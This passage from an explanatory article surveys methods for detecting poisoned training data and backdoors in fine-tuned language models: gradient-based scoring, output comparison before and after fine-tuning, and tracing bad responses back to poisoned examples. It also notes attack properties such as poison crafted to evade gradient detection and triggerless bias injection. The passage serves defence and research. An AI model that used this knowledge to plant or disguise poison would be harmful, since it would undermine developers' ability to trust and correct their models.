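The models mostly kept their performance on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. This is good evidence that a score based on gradients can find risky data that a content filter misses. But nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, so the experiment doesn't measure how much planted poison the score would find. An attacker who knew the method could also try to make poison whose gradient doesn't resemble those of the unsafe responses. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining their score with methods designed to detect poison, but leave this to future work.

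The defender must also decide which bad behaviour to look for. Unsafe responses to harmful requests probably wouldn't help find a backdoor that produces gibberish, or one that makes a model recommend a particular company.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for the effects of poison after training, without scoring any of the data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks that insert biased content into a fine-tuned model's responses on one kind of task, such as summarisation, without using a trigger phrase. The method needs only the model's outputs from before and after fine-tuning. It first shortlists tasks that the attacker may have targeted, then looks for biased content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's responses to those tasks but not in the original model's.

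Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families. The method detected more of the attacks that worked well and raised few false alarms on clean models. The developer doesn't need to know the target task or the biased content in advance, but the method would probably still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

Once a test has found a bad response, the developer can try to trace it back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests this on a model fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples, 5% of which were poisoned so that a short trigger changes the sentiment of the model's responses. The search starts from a prompt that already produced the bad behaviour. Scores based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, but a method that used gradients of the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples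 with nearly 100% precision. The developer could then remove them and retrain, which is practical after fine-tuning but could be very expensive after pretraining.
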